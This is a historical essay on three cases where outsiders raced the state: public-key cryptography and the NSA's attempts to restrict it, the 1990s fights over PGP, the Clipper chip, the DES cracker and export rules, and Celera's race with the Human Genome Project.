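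GCHQ compared the method with couriers who already served a known set of users, and the couriers were cheaper. Diffie and Hellman were thinking of businesses that could not use couriers at all. Ellis seems to have accepted that the academics saw more in the idea. Asecuritysite's *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) quotes him as telling Diffie that "you people made much more of it than we did."

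### The NSA tries to stop publication

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secret material, but it still regarded their technique as classified. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited John Pasta, who ran the NSF's mathematics and computing division, to discuss grants for cryptography. Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the NSA any control over the grants.

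That July, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers and was about to host a conference on the subject. He warned that cryptography came under arms export regulations and that many of the papers needed government approval. He did not mention his employer, but *Science* soon identified it. Johnson says that Meyer acted on his own, although others at the agency were considering the same approach. The journalist who broke the story suspected that the NSA had used Meyer to deliver a threat it could deny.

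Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he and his students could still present their work. Schwartz thought publishing was legal and said the university would defend them in court but could not go to jail for them. He advised against letting the students speak, because a tenured professor could better withstand a long trial. On 10 October 1977 Hellman gave the talks at Cornell University while Merkle and another student, Steve Pohlig, stood beside him on stage. The conference passed without incident.

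Admiral Bobby Inman, who had taken over the NSA in the same week as Meyer's letter, first tried to get a new law. His staff drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive work on cryptography for up to five years, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress and President Carter both wanted less military control over technology, and the bill made no progress.

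The government could also order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal NSA history of two such cases. The agency failed to block a patent by George Davida, an NSF-funded academic. In April 1978 it considered a secrecy order for Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler. Its research and communications-security directorates both opposed the order, and one official argued that so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman requested the order anyway. Nicolai fought it and eventually got his patent.

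Inman then turned to persuasion. He visited Berkeley, where he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour, until a vice chancellor asked everyone to suppose that Inman was telling the truth. The American Council on Education, a university association, agreed to broker a compromise. Authors could choose to submit papers to a five-member board on which the NSA would hold a minority of seats. Davida opposed any controls, but Hellman voted in favour. The board asked for very few changes, and the system lasted about ten years before it collapsed because cryptography had too many uses by then.

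Research funding gave the NSA more influence. Inman got the Office of Naval Research to agree to coordinate future cryptography grants with the agency, which also set up its own grant program. Hellman was one of the first applicants. When Adleman applied to the NSF in 1979, the NSA offered to pay for his research instead. He protested, fearing that the agency would classify his results, and then got his NSF grant.

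Unlike the German army, which closed down the rocket societies once Hitler was in power, the NSA had to work within free-speech laws, and it tried to restrict public-key cryptography only after the main ideas were in print. *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* (Leung, 2019) compares cryptography with aerospace and biotechnology in the United States and finds that as a technology matures, the state consistently tries to stop firms and researchers from spreading it to foreign rivals. With public-key cryptography, the attempt began within a year of publication, before there were any products to sell.

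The harm the NSA feared was slow to arrive. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, warned in 1979 that better commercial devices and a better-informed world would erode the agency's advantage. Inman later said that far less foreign traffic became encrypted than he had expected, because hardly anyone apart from governments wanted the equipment. Cocks dates the first commercial products to about 1985. The US government was an early customer, as the NSA adopted RSA for its STU-III secure telephone. Wide public use came only with the internet and the fights of the 1990s over encryption software and export rules.

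### DES and a second hidden lead

Academics were meanwhile arguing with the NSA about an ordinary cipher, in which both sides share a key. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked companies to propose a cipher to protect government computer data. The best candidate came from IBM, which had developed a cipher for its computers and supplied it to Lloyds Bank in London to protect cash machines. The NSA gave IBM's project leader a security clearance and worked with him on a new version, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

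Critics complained that the DES key was too short. IBM had planned on 64 bits, the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying them all took 256 times less work than with 64 bits. Hellman and others estimated that a machine costing about $9 million could try every key. Critics also worried that the NSA might have hidden a weakness in the S-boxes, the tables that DES uses to replace small groups of bits with others. Nobody had published the reasons for choosing these tables.

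The critics were right that the NSA helped shorten the key. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the agency had weakened DES "totally false", but Corrigan-Gibbs uses the declassified history to show that his denial was misleading at best.

They were wrong about the S-boxes, which were unusually strong. In 1990 two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (who had also worked on RSA), published a new way of attacking ciphers. The attacker has the cipher encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results. If the S-boxes turn certain input differences into certain output differences more often than chance would, the attacker can use the pattern to recover parts of the key. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) develops the method at book length. DES resisted the attack much better than it would have with randomly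 chosen S-boxes.

DES was deliberately designed to resist the attack. According to the Wikipedia article *Data Encryption Standard*, IBM researchers had discovered the attack in 1974, and the NSA asked them to keep it secret because it worked against many other ciphers. Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that they had built in protection from the beginning. Because of that protection, the attack needs more than 10¹⁵ bytes (a million gigabytes) of chosen text.

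IBM held part of this hidden lead. It was too large to count as a small private group, but it was outside government, and it kept a discovery from academics for about sixteen years because an intelligence agency asked it to.

### How hidden leads distort the record

Diffie and Hellman ended their 1976 paper by claiming that professionals had been better at breaking codes, but that new types of cipher had come mainly from amateurs. They cited Thomas Jefferson and the four people who separately invented the rotor machine, the main cipher device of the mid-twentieth century. They could judge only from the public record, which left out inventions that governments had kept secret. One of these was the central idea of their own paper, which GCHQ had already found.

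| Idea | Known in secret | Made public | Length of hidden lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret messages are possible without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| A cipher based on multiplying primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest and colleagues, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange using powers | Williamson, autumn 1974, on Cocks's dating | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 2 years |
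| Digital signatures | no known case | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | none known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | about 16 years |

The state thus invented public-key cryptography first, but no one has shown that it was also first to demonstrate it or use it at scale. Academics published it first, and the products people eventually used grew out of their papers. The academics' work cost little because the hard part was mathematics that Cocks could do in his head. That made it easy for outsiders to catch up without knowing the state was ahead.

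They had no way to check, though rumours circulated. In 1982 Diffie visited Ellis in Cheltenham, where GCHQ is based, and asked him in a pub how he had come to invent non-secret encryption. Ellis replied, "That is what you did. Who said I did?" GCHQ disclosed the work in 1997, mainly because Cocks was about to give a public talk on a related idea and expected awkward questions. Ellis died a few weeks before the talk.

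These two leads came to light partly by chance, so there may be others that nobody has disclosed. Any count of the times outsiders beat a secretive agency is therefore a maximum, at least in fields where an agency can do the work with a few people and no visible equipment. A lead is harder to hide when the work needs a rocket range or a large factory.

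## Free encryption software and the Clipper chip, 1991–2000

In the 1970s the NSA failed to stop academics from publishing public-key cryptography. By 1991 a single programmer could turn the published methods into software that anyone could copy for free. The US government spent the next decade trying to keep its ability to read private messages by promoting its own encryption chip and restricting encryption exports.

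### Pretty Good Privacy

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a freelance programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Jarvis and Martin write in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that he worked faster because of proposed legislation, including a bill in which Senator Joe Biden called for the government to be able to recover the plain text of messages.

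PGP combined methods that others had invented. RSA, the public-key method from MIT, is too slow for long messages, so PGP encrypts the message with an ordinary cipher and a random key, then encrypts only that short key with the recipient's public RSA key. Version 2.0, released in September 1992, used IDEA, a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys.

Version 2.0 also let users vouch for one another's keys. If Alice has checked that a public key belongs to Bob, she can sign it, and people who trust Alice can rely on it. This eased GCHQ's old worry about authentication without a central authority.

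In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2001) recalls sending the first version of PGP to a couple of friends. One posted it on Peacenet, a network used by political activists around the world. The other posted it on many American bulletin boards and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, where he labelled it "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label didn't stop anyone abroad from copying it. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) describes how volunteers from Amsterdam to Auckland helped write version 2.0, which came out in ten foreign languages.

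The government classed PGP as a munition, and exporting it without a licence carried up to 51 months in prison. In 1993 US Customs opened a criminal investigation, two months before the White House announced its own encryption chip. Jarvis and Martin suspect a connection but have no direct evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996. They gave no reason and, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, warned people not to infer any change of policy.

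Zimmermann's program made strong encryption available to anyone with a computer, but few people used it. Even opponents of the government's policy, such as Bruce Schneier, thought the program was too hard for ordinary users.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by agreeing to buy a large number of the devices. But the idea predated AT&T's device. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, said that work on it had begun about five years earlier.

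The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, but it also gave the government a way to decrypt them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the steps:

1. The factory programs a unique key into each chip. One part of the key goes to an office in the Department of Commerce and the other to an office in the Treasury. Neither part is any use alone.
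2. During each call, the chip transmits its serial number and the key for that call, which it has encrypted with its unique key.
3. Police tapping the line use a special decoder to read the serial number. They then take it to the two offices, with a court order for the wiretap.
4. The police combine the two parts of the unique key, recover the key for the call and listen to both sides.

Nobody outside government had to use Clipper, and the administration promised not to propose a law limiting other encryption (Federal Register, 1994). Criminals could therefore use other encryption, or encrypt a message with DES before putting it through Clipper equipment. NIST conceded that nobody could detect the DES encryption until they had removed the Clipper layer.

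Leung counts 320 public comments on the proposal, all but two of them negative. The Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also objected. In 1994 an AT&T researcher revealed a flaw in the system, which further damaged confidence in it.

The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper phones to get the market started. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015), AT&T sold fewer than 8,000 others, mostly to buyers in Venezuela and the Middle East. These figures may be too high, since the National Research Council puts AT&T's sales by early 1996 at 10,000 to 15,000, including models without the chip. NIST had estimated that the offices holding the keys would cost $14 million to set up and about $16 million a year to run. For 17,000 phones, the running cost alone would have been more than $900 per phone each year.

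In July 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced a new version of the plan, in which private companies would hold the keys. That October he offered to let firms export 56-bit encryption for two years if they promised to build such products. They would have to renew their export licences every six months. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to work on the idea, but few seem to have been committed to it. Jim Bidzos, whose company RSA Data Security was a founding member, wrote in the *New York Times* in September 1997 that the plan was like handing the government the keys to people's lives. The administration gave up on the plan around the end of that year.

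### The machine that broke DES

Officials were also telling Congress that DES was too strong for them to break. At a House hearing in June 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked William Crowell, the NSA's deputy director, how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would take to decrypt a message. Crowell answered, "64 bits, 7,000 years." In early 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that decrypting a single DES message had taken 14,000 computers more than four months, and that the FBI lacked such resources.

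The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit in San Francisco, built a machine to prove them wrong. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the project's budget at about $210,000, of which $80,000 went on design and testing and the rest on materials. The core team had fewer than ten people, all part-time, and volunteers wrote the software.

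The machine was an ordinary personal computer connected to about 1,500 custom chips, which tried one key after another. The chips contained 37,050 search units, each testing 2.5 million keys a second, for a total of about 93 billion keys a second. At that rate the machine could try all 2⁵⁶ DES keys in nine days, and would find the right one in four and a half days on average. On 15 July 1998 it won a public contest in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the keys. Tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet had set the previous record of 39 days. Six months later, the machine and nearly 100,000 PCs together found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes (EFF, 1999).

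As keys get longer, trying every possible key quickly becomes impractical. The table assumes a machine that tests each cipher's keys as fast as EFF's machine tested DES keys.

| Key length | Example | Average time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | software for export under a 1992 agreement | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | DES | 4.5 days |
| 64 bits | Crowell's example | about 3 years |
| 80 bits | Skipjack, in the Clipper chip | about 200,000 years |
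| 128 bits | IDEA, in PGP | about 6 × 10¹⁹ years |

Crowell's figure may have been correct for a general-purpose supercomputer, but it was a poor guide to what a government could do. Experts had known for years that custom chips were far cheaper for this job. Hellman and others had estimated the cost of a custom-chip machine in the 1970s. In 1993 Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research designed one that would cost under a million dollars and find a key every three hours, as Diffie (1998) recalls in his foreword to EFF's book on the project.

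EFF described its machine as the first *unclassified* hardware for breaking DES, and the NSA may well have already had its own. If so, EFF led only in public demonstration, and officials were hiding their lead from the legislators who were deciding how much encryption to allow.

### The end of most export controls

EFF published its complete design only on paper, because posting it on the internet might have been a crime. Phil Karn, a programmer, had already tested the distinction between printed and electronic code. In 1994 he asked to export a disk containing code from Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*, which had sold more than 1,500 copies abroad. The State Department ruled that the disk was a defence article. Karn sued, and a judge in Washington dismissed the case in March 1996.

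The export rules also weakened encryption sold inside the United States, though no law banned strong encryption there. In 1992 the NSA agreed to faster export approval for products with 40-bit keys, which a personal computer could then break in about a month. Most companies did not want the cost of making a separate, stronger version for the home market, as the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains, and many sold only the weak one.

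In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the arms export list to the Commerce Department's list. In September 1998 Vice President Gore let companies send encryption products to their foreign subsidiaries and raised the permitted key lengths closer to what buyers wanted. In January 2000 the White House removed the limits on key length for mass-market products. Some other products still needed licences, and the terms were stricter for sales to foreign governments.

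The government also chose the replacement for DES through an open competition instead of designing it in secret. NIST invited cryptographers from any country to submit ciphers and to look for weaknesses in one another's designs. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, won in 2000, and their cipher became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year, with keys of at least 128 bits. Anyone could inspect its design, unlike that of Skipjack, which the government had asked the public to trust less than a decade earlier.

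### Why the government gave way

Officials hardly noticed PGP, so it probably doesn't explain why the plan for government access to keys failed, even though nobody could recall the software once copies had spread around the world. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from both sides about the plan's failure. Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the White House's work on encryption, called PGP "background noise". Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, said the agency expected small developers to make mistakes that it could exploit. It was much more worried about large companies.

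Foreign suppliers worried officials more. In June 1993 an American software trade group counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. If American companies could sell only encryption that the US government could read, foreign customers could buy elsewhere, and American intelligence would know less about what they were using. The policy might still have worked if other countries had adopted it. France supported it, but in 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse it and the European Commission rejected it.

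Microsoft and RSA Data Security made the commercial argument forcefully in Washington. McConnell thought industry was the biggest factor, and most other interviewees agreed it mattered a great deal. Baker pointed out that hardly anyone checked whether foreign customers would refuse such products, so the argument may have succeeded partly because of who made it. The interviews took place more than twenty years later, and only about a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached took part.

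The effect of the court cases is harder to judge. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code was speech and that the export rules violated the First Amendment. McConnell said that briefings for senior officials never mentioned such cases, but Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, considered them the main reason the policy failed. They may have affected the export rules more than the key-holding plan, because a federal appeals panel sided with Bernstein in May 1999, after the plan had failed but before the rules changed.

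Congress was also considering bills to loosen the export rules. The NSA preferred that the administration rewrite the rules, because it expected a law from Congress to harm its interests more. By then the agency had another reason to compromise because it wanted more money to break into computers, as strong ciphers and fibre-optic cables were making messages harder to intercept. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* argues that compromising on exports helped the agency bargain for those funds.

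### Other ways to get the data

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about PRISM, a program the agency had begun in 2007. Under PRISM, the NSA collected emails, chats and files from companies including Google, Facebook and Apple. According to one document, the program had contributed to more than 77,000 intelligence reports. Google and Apple denied taking part. If a company could read its customers' data, the NSA could get the data from the company without breaking the encryption that protected it in transit.

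Through another program, Bullrun, the NSA attacked encryption itself. It used supercomputers, worked with companies and tried to insert weaknesses into commercial products and international standards. In 2010 GCHQ described this as an aggressive, decade-long effort, so it would have begun around when the export rules were relaxed.

The best-known example was a standard the NSA wrote for generating random numbers. Encryption programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that the standard could contain a back door. The *New York Times* reported in 2013 that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had planted the weakness, although the newspaper did not publish the memos. RSA, the company that had fought Clipper, used the standard's generator by default in one of its products.

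The government had lost the public argument but secretly regained much of its access. The Snowden leaks then reduced that access. In 2014 Apple and Google announced they would encrypt phones by default, and WhatsApp began encrypting messages so that only the sender and recipient could read them. Strong encryption reached the general public through some of the world's largest companies, more than twenty years after Zimmermann released PGP.

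In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock the iPhone of a gunman from the mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after reportedly finding another way in. British officials have since suggested that companies silently add a government participant to encrypted chats. Others have proposed scanning images on people's phones for child abuse material before they are encrypted. Companies and civil-liberties groups objected to both ideas.

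Jim Dempsey, who campaigned against Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that inertia favoured the government in the 1990s, when strong encryption was still rare, but now favours industry. A government can still put pressure on a single company. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for online backups, after press reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access.

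## Celera and the Human Genome Project, 1998–2003

The US government had tried to hold back private encryption. When the company Celera set out to overtake the government's program for sequencing human DNA, the government and its partners instead worked faster and released the results for free.

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases and written as A, C, G and T. Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its bases. The human genome, one full set of human DNA, has about 3 billion of them. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to sequence the genome in 15 years for $3 billion. The US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) led the project, with the NIH working through its National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The Wellcome Trust, a charity, funded the main British laboratory, the Sanger Centre. In May 1998, CBS News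 reported that the project was halfway through its schedule but had sequenced only about 3 per cent of the genome.

That month, Perkin-Elmer (1998), which made sequencing machines, announced that it would form a company with Craig Venter, a former NIH biologist, to sequence most of the human genome in three years. The partners thought this might cost $200 million. TIME's *The Race Is Over* (2000) reports that Perkin-Elmer invested $300 million in the company, soon named Celera Genomics.

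### Two ways to sequence a genome

The machines of the 1990s could read only about 500 to 750 letters at a time. Laboratories therefore broke many copies of the DNA into random fragments, read the fragments and used a computer to join the ones that overlapped. This is shotgun sequencing. Suppose the DNA is CATTAGGCTGAC and the laboratory gets three reads:

```
CATTAG
   TAGGCT
      GCTGAC
```

The top read ends in TAG and the middle one begins with it, so the computer joins them there. It joins the middle and bottom reads at GCT and recovers the whole sequence.

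Repeats make this harder. Suppose a longer sequence contains GATTACA three times (the spaces are only for legibility):

CCT GATTACA CGC GATTACA TCT GATTACA AGT

A six-letter read is too short to span the seven-letter sequence GATTACA. If CGC and TCT swapped places, the laboratory would get the same reads, so the computer can't determine which comes first. The human genome is full of repeats, many of them much longer than a read.

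The Human Genome Project dealt with repeats by making a map first. Its scientists cut the genome into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 letters and copied each piece, called a clone, in bacteria. They used landmarks in the DNA to work out where each clone belonged, then shotgun-sequenced the clones one at a time. In the example above, a clone containing the first 15 letters would include CGC but not TCT, so CGC must come first.

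Celera planned to skip the map and shred the whole genome at once, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. To get past the repeats, it read both ends of fragments whose approximate length it knew. If it took a 15-letter fragment from the start of the example, it would read CCTGAT at one end and ACGCGA at the other. If TCT came first, the far end would read ATCTGA. Celera could therefore work out the order from the pair of reads without reading through the repeat between them. Its real fragments were about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters long.

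In 1995 Venter's research institute had used this method to sequence the 1.8 million letters of a bacterium's genome, the first complete genome of a free-living organism. Two scientists proposed in 1997 to use it on the human genome, which is about 1,600 times as long, but the public project turned them down. Its leaders agreed that the method would produce a great deal of sequence, but doubted that it would save much money, because making maps and preparing clones made up less than 10 per cent of the cost of sequencing and they expected mistakes in the assembly to be expensive to fix.

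### Celera's sequencing factory

*The Celera paper* (Weitzman, 2001) describes a factory-scale operation with 300 automatic sequencers that produced 175,000 reads a day. The machines had a list price of $300,000 each, or $90 million in total. Each needed about 15 minutes of attention a day, so Celera could run production with about 65 people. The company tested its methods on the fruit fly, in collaboration with a public project in Berkeley, before starting on human DNA in September 1999.

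By 17 June 2000, a little over nine months later, Celera had 14.8 billion letters of human sequence, enough to cover the genome 5.1 times. A laboratory has to cover the genome several times because random reads pile up in some places and miss others. If the reads land purely by chance, a simple formula gives the share they miss:

share of letters missed ≈ e^(−coverage)

5.1-fold coverage misses about 0.6 per cent of the genome, or some 18 million letters. Celera had planned tenfold coverage, which would miss only about 130,000. Venter, Adams and colleagues explain in *The Sequence of the Human Genome* that they halved the target partly because they could add the sequence the public project was publishing.

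Assembling the reads was also a large computing job. Celera's program compared every read with every other one, which took 40 machines four to five days. It found more false matches between copies of repeated sequences than true overlaps. It identified the false matches partly by looking for places where too many reads piled up.

Public money had helped Celera in other ways, as it had helped many private groups. According to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *Private Sector and HGP*, the Department of Energy had supported the work behind the sequencer's optical system and developed the type of bacterial clone that both sides used. The archive belongs to the public project, which had an interest in pointing this out.

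Celera's $300 million and the government's $3 billion, which are often compared, covered different work. The $3 billion was the projected cost to the United States of a much broader program, which included mapping, new technology, the genomes of other organisms, and research on ethics. NHGRI puts the actual US total at about $2.7 billion. It estimates that the first draft of the human genome cost about $300 million worldwide, and that refining it into a finished sequence cost another $150 million. The draft figure excludes mapping, which probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

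Celera had about as much money as the public project spent on its draft of the genome. Its staff was small, but its budget was small only compared with that of the entire Human Genome Project.

### How the public project responded

The Wellcome Trust was already considering a request from the Sanger Centre for money to work faster when Celera's plans became public. Within days, the Trust raised the centre's share of the genome from one-sixth to one-third, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?*. The project's leaders also decided to produce a "working draft" covering about 90 per cent of the genome and to close the gaps later. They first planned to finish the draft by December 2001, but in March 1999 they brought the deadline forward to spring 2000.

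Funders then gave the sequencing laboratories more money. NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American centres, and CORDIS's *Human genome project accelerates towards goal* reports that the Wellcome Trust released £48 million to the Sanger Centre over 12 months. The project concentrated the work in five large centres, some of which bought the same machines that Celera used. Perkin-Elmer, which owned about 80 per cent of Celera, was therefore selling equipment to both sides. The Department of Energy's centre held trials and chose a competitor's machine.

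The two sides also had different rules for releasing data. In 1996 the public project's scientists met in Bermuda and agreed to publish new sequence within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of these rules, describes an earlier policy that John Sulston at the Sanger Centre and Robert Waterston in St Louis followed while sequencing a roundworm. They posted any stretch longer than 1,000 letters as soon as they had checked it, without waiting to finish or analyse it.

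Celera promised to release data every three months. When the Human Genome Project's leaders objected, Venter replied that a company did not have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes the exchange. Celera later dropped the quarterly releases, saying that it had no interim assemblies to report. It planned to make money by selling access to its database and software for analysing it, and by patenting some genes.

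Celera could download everything the public laboratories produced, but they couldn't use Celera's data. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* (2001) explains that the laboratories would have had to promise not to redistribute it, which would have defeated the project's purpose. The free data also had a drawback for Celera, because some of the public sequence contained DNA from other organisms.

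By early 2000 the two sides were openly insulting each other. Francis Collins, who ran NHGRI and unofficially led the public project, had compared Venter's planned version to *Mad* magazine. President Clinton sent his science adviser a note that read, "Fix it…make these guys work together." Collins and Venter both had reasons to settle. Collins's colleagues at the NIH were pressing him to make peace, and Celera's share price had fallen from $189 to $149.25 after Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair said in March that genome data should be free.

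Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's part of the project, invited Venter and Collins to his house for pizza and beer on 7 May. After two more meetings they agreed to announce their results together, publish separately but at the same time, and try to stop criticising each other in public. They made the joint announcement at the White House on 26 June, the day after Celera completed its first assembly.

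TIME reported that insiders considered Celera well ahead. The public project had read 97 per cent of the genome's letters but knew the order of only 53 per cent, and Collins said assembling the rest would take a couple of years. The two sides published their drafts in February 2001, Celera in *Science* and the public project in *Nature*.

### The dispute over who won

The truce broke down soon after the two sides published their papers. In March 2002, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who all ran laboratories in the public project, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had produced neither an independent sequence nor a real test of its method.

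"On the Sequencing of the Human Genome", a 2002 paper by leaders of the public project, objected mainly that Celera had never published an assembly made only from its own data. Instead, Celera had taken stretches that the public project had already assembled and cut them by computer into artificial reads of 550 letters. Celera said it did this to break up any mistakes in the public assemblies. But each artificial read overlapped the next by half, so the reads covered every letter of those stretches exactly twice. Real reads with twofold coverage would land at random and miss about 14 per cent of the letters.

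To see how much this mattered, Waterston and colleagues cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 and reassembled it. With evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage, half of the result lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads, that length was under 2,000 letters at twofold coverage and 11,000 at fivefold. They concluded that Celera's artificial reads had preserved much of the public project's work. They also pointed out that Celera had based its biological findings on a version of the genome built with the help of the public clones and maps. They expected whole-genome shotgun sequencing to be useful for the mouse and did not argue that it could never work on a large genome.

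Myers, Sutton and colleagues at Celera replied the following month in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. They said they had cut up 677,708 separate stretches of public sequence with no overall order, rather than an assembled genome. They thought chromosome 22 was a misleading test because it makes up only 1 per cent of the genome and its sequence was already finished, whereas 80 per cent of the public data was still rough. When they repeated the experiment with all the public data and allowed for reading errors, the artificial reads formed about 2.1 million pieces, three times as many as the stretches they were cut from.

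Myers and colleagues said the order of Celera's sequence came from the company's own paired reads. Half of their sequence lay in ordered runs of more than 3.56 million letters, compared with 270,000 for the public draft. They also found that about 420 million letters appeared in only one of the two drafts, so Celera's version was not just a copy of the public one.

The reply is convincing about how Celera ordered the sequence, since the public stretches contained no information about how they fitted together over long distances. It does not show that Celera could have assembled the genome without them, and Myers and colleagues conceded that neither of their assemblies relied purely on the method.

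A better test came in 2004, when Istrail, Sutton and colleagues published *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies*. They described an assembly that Celera had made in December 2001 from its own reads. The only public sequence in it was 104,000 pairs of reads from the ends of clones. They compared this assembly and several earlier versions with the public project's nearly complete sequence from October 2003.

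| Assembly | Sequence data | Share of the 2003 sequence covered | Share of that in the right order | Half lies in unbroken stretches of at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public project, December 2000 | public | 87% | 73% | 110,000 letters |
| Celera, as published in February 2001 | Celera and public | 88% | 79% | 98,000 letters |
| Public project, December 2001 | public | 93% | 77% | 575,000 letters |
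| Celera, December 2001 | Celera, plus public clone ends | 93% | 96% | 23,000 letters |

Celera's data could therefore produce a draft that covered as much of the genome as the public version of the same date. Celera's draft was in much better order but had far more small gaps. When Istrail and colleagues added the public data, they recovered only 3.4 per cent more of the genome. Venter, a co-author, said he hoped this would end "all this whining" about whether Celera had needed the public data (Holding, 2004, *Celera defends human sequence*).

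But Celera made this assembly about 18 months after the White House announcement, with better software than it had used for the 2001 paper, and it still relied on public maps to place the sequence on chromosomes. Waterston and colleagues were right that Celera's 2001 paper did not prove the method worked without public data, but the Sanger Institute went too far when it concluded that year that pure whole-genome shotgun sequencing had failed.

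Whole-genome shotgun sequencing was weak on long duplications, where two large parts of the genome are almost identical. Holding's *Refining the genome* reports a comparison led by Evan Eichler, who also worked on the 2004 study. His group found that the method did very well on 95 per cent of the gene-bearing part of the genome but failed on duplications longer than 20,000 letters that were more than 98 per cent identical.

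Later projects mostly adopted Celera's approach, often combining it with clones. The public consortium that sequenced the mouse began with sixfold shotgun coverage of the whole genome, fitted the results to a map of clones, and used the clones to finish the sequence. *Improving Phrap-Based Assembly of the Rat Using “Reliable” Overlaps* notes that most draft genomes came from the whole-genome method or a hybrid of this kind. Celera did the most to show that the method could work on large genomes, though it did not invent it. The public project produced the first finished human sequence, which Celera never attempted.

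### What lasted

Celera found it hard to make money from its lead. By mid-2000 it had signed up five large drug companies and Vanderbilt University, and Venter expected it to make a profit within a couple of years. But its customers were paying for a more convenient version of data that was becoming available for free. In January 2002 Venter stepped down as the company moved towards developing drugs. Celera's scientists eventually put its human assemblies in GenBank, the free public database.

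Falling costs would have eroded Celera's lead even without a public competitor. NHGRI estimates that sequencing a second reference genome would have cost about $50 million in 2003. By late 2015, a draft of one person's genome cost less than $1,500.

The public sequence became the standard. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* says the 2000 draft had more than 150,000 gaps, while the version announced in April 2003 had fewer than 400 and covered 92 per cent of the genome. *Minimal Absent Words in Four Human Genome Assemblies* describes GRCh37, a later standard reference, as an upgrade of the public project's original sequence. On 31 March 2022, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, a publicly funded group, announced that it had filled the remaining gaps.

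Celera's most important effect may therefore have been to speed up the public project. The timing supports this, as the Wellcome Trust acted within days and the project brought its draft forward twice in the year after Celera's launch. Collins admitted that Venter had "stirred the pot". The project had previously aimed for a finished sequence, so its decision to publish a rough draft first also looks like a response to a competitor.

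The public project may also have sped up for reasons other than competition from Celera. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reports that the project's leaders credited the efficiency and accuracy of their pilot work, although some researchers thought competition had also played a part. The Sanger Centre had asked for more money before it knew about Celera. Perkin-Elmer's new sequencer would have made the public laboratories faster even if the company had sold the machines without starting a rival project.

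The US budget does not show a sudden reaction either. According to the Human Genome Project Information Archive's *Budget*, annual US funding rose 40 per cent from 1994 to 1997, from $190 million to $267 million, and another 35 per cent over the next three years, to $361 million. Funding was already growing quickly, so Celera probably changed how the project spent its money more than how much it received.

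Celera probably brought the public draft forward by a year or more. It is less clear whether Celera sped up the finished sequence, which arrived in 2003 instead of 2005. New machines and the lessons of the pilot phase would have shortened that work anyway, and the public laboratories still had to close the gaps after Celera stopped competing with them.

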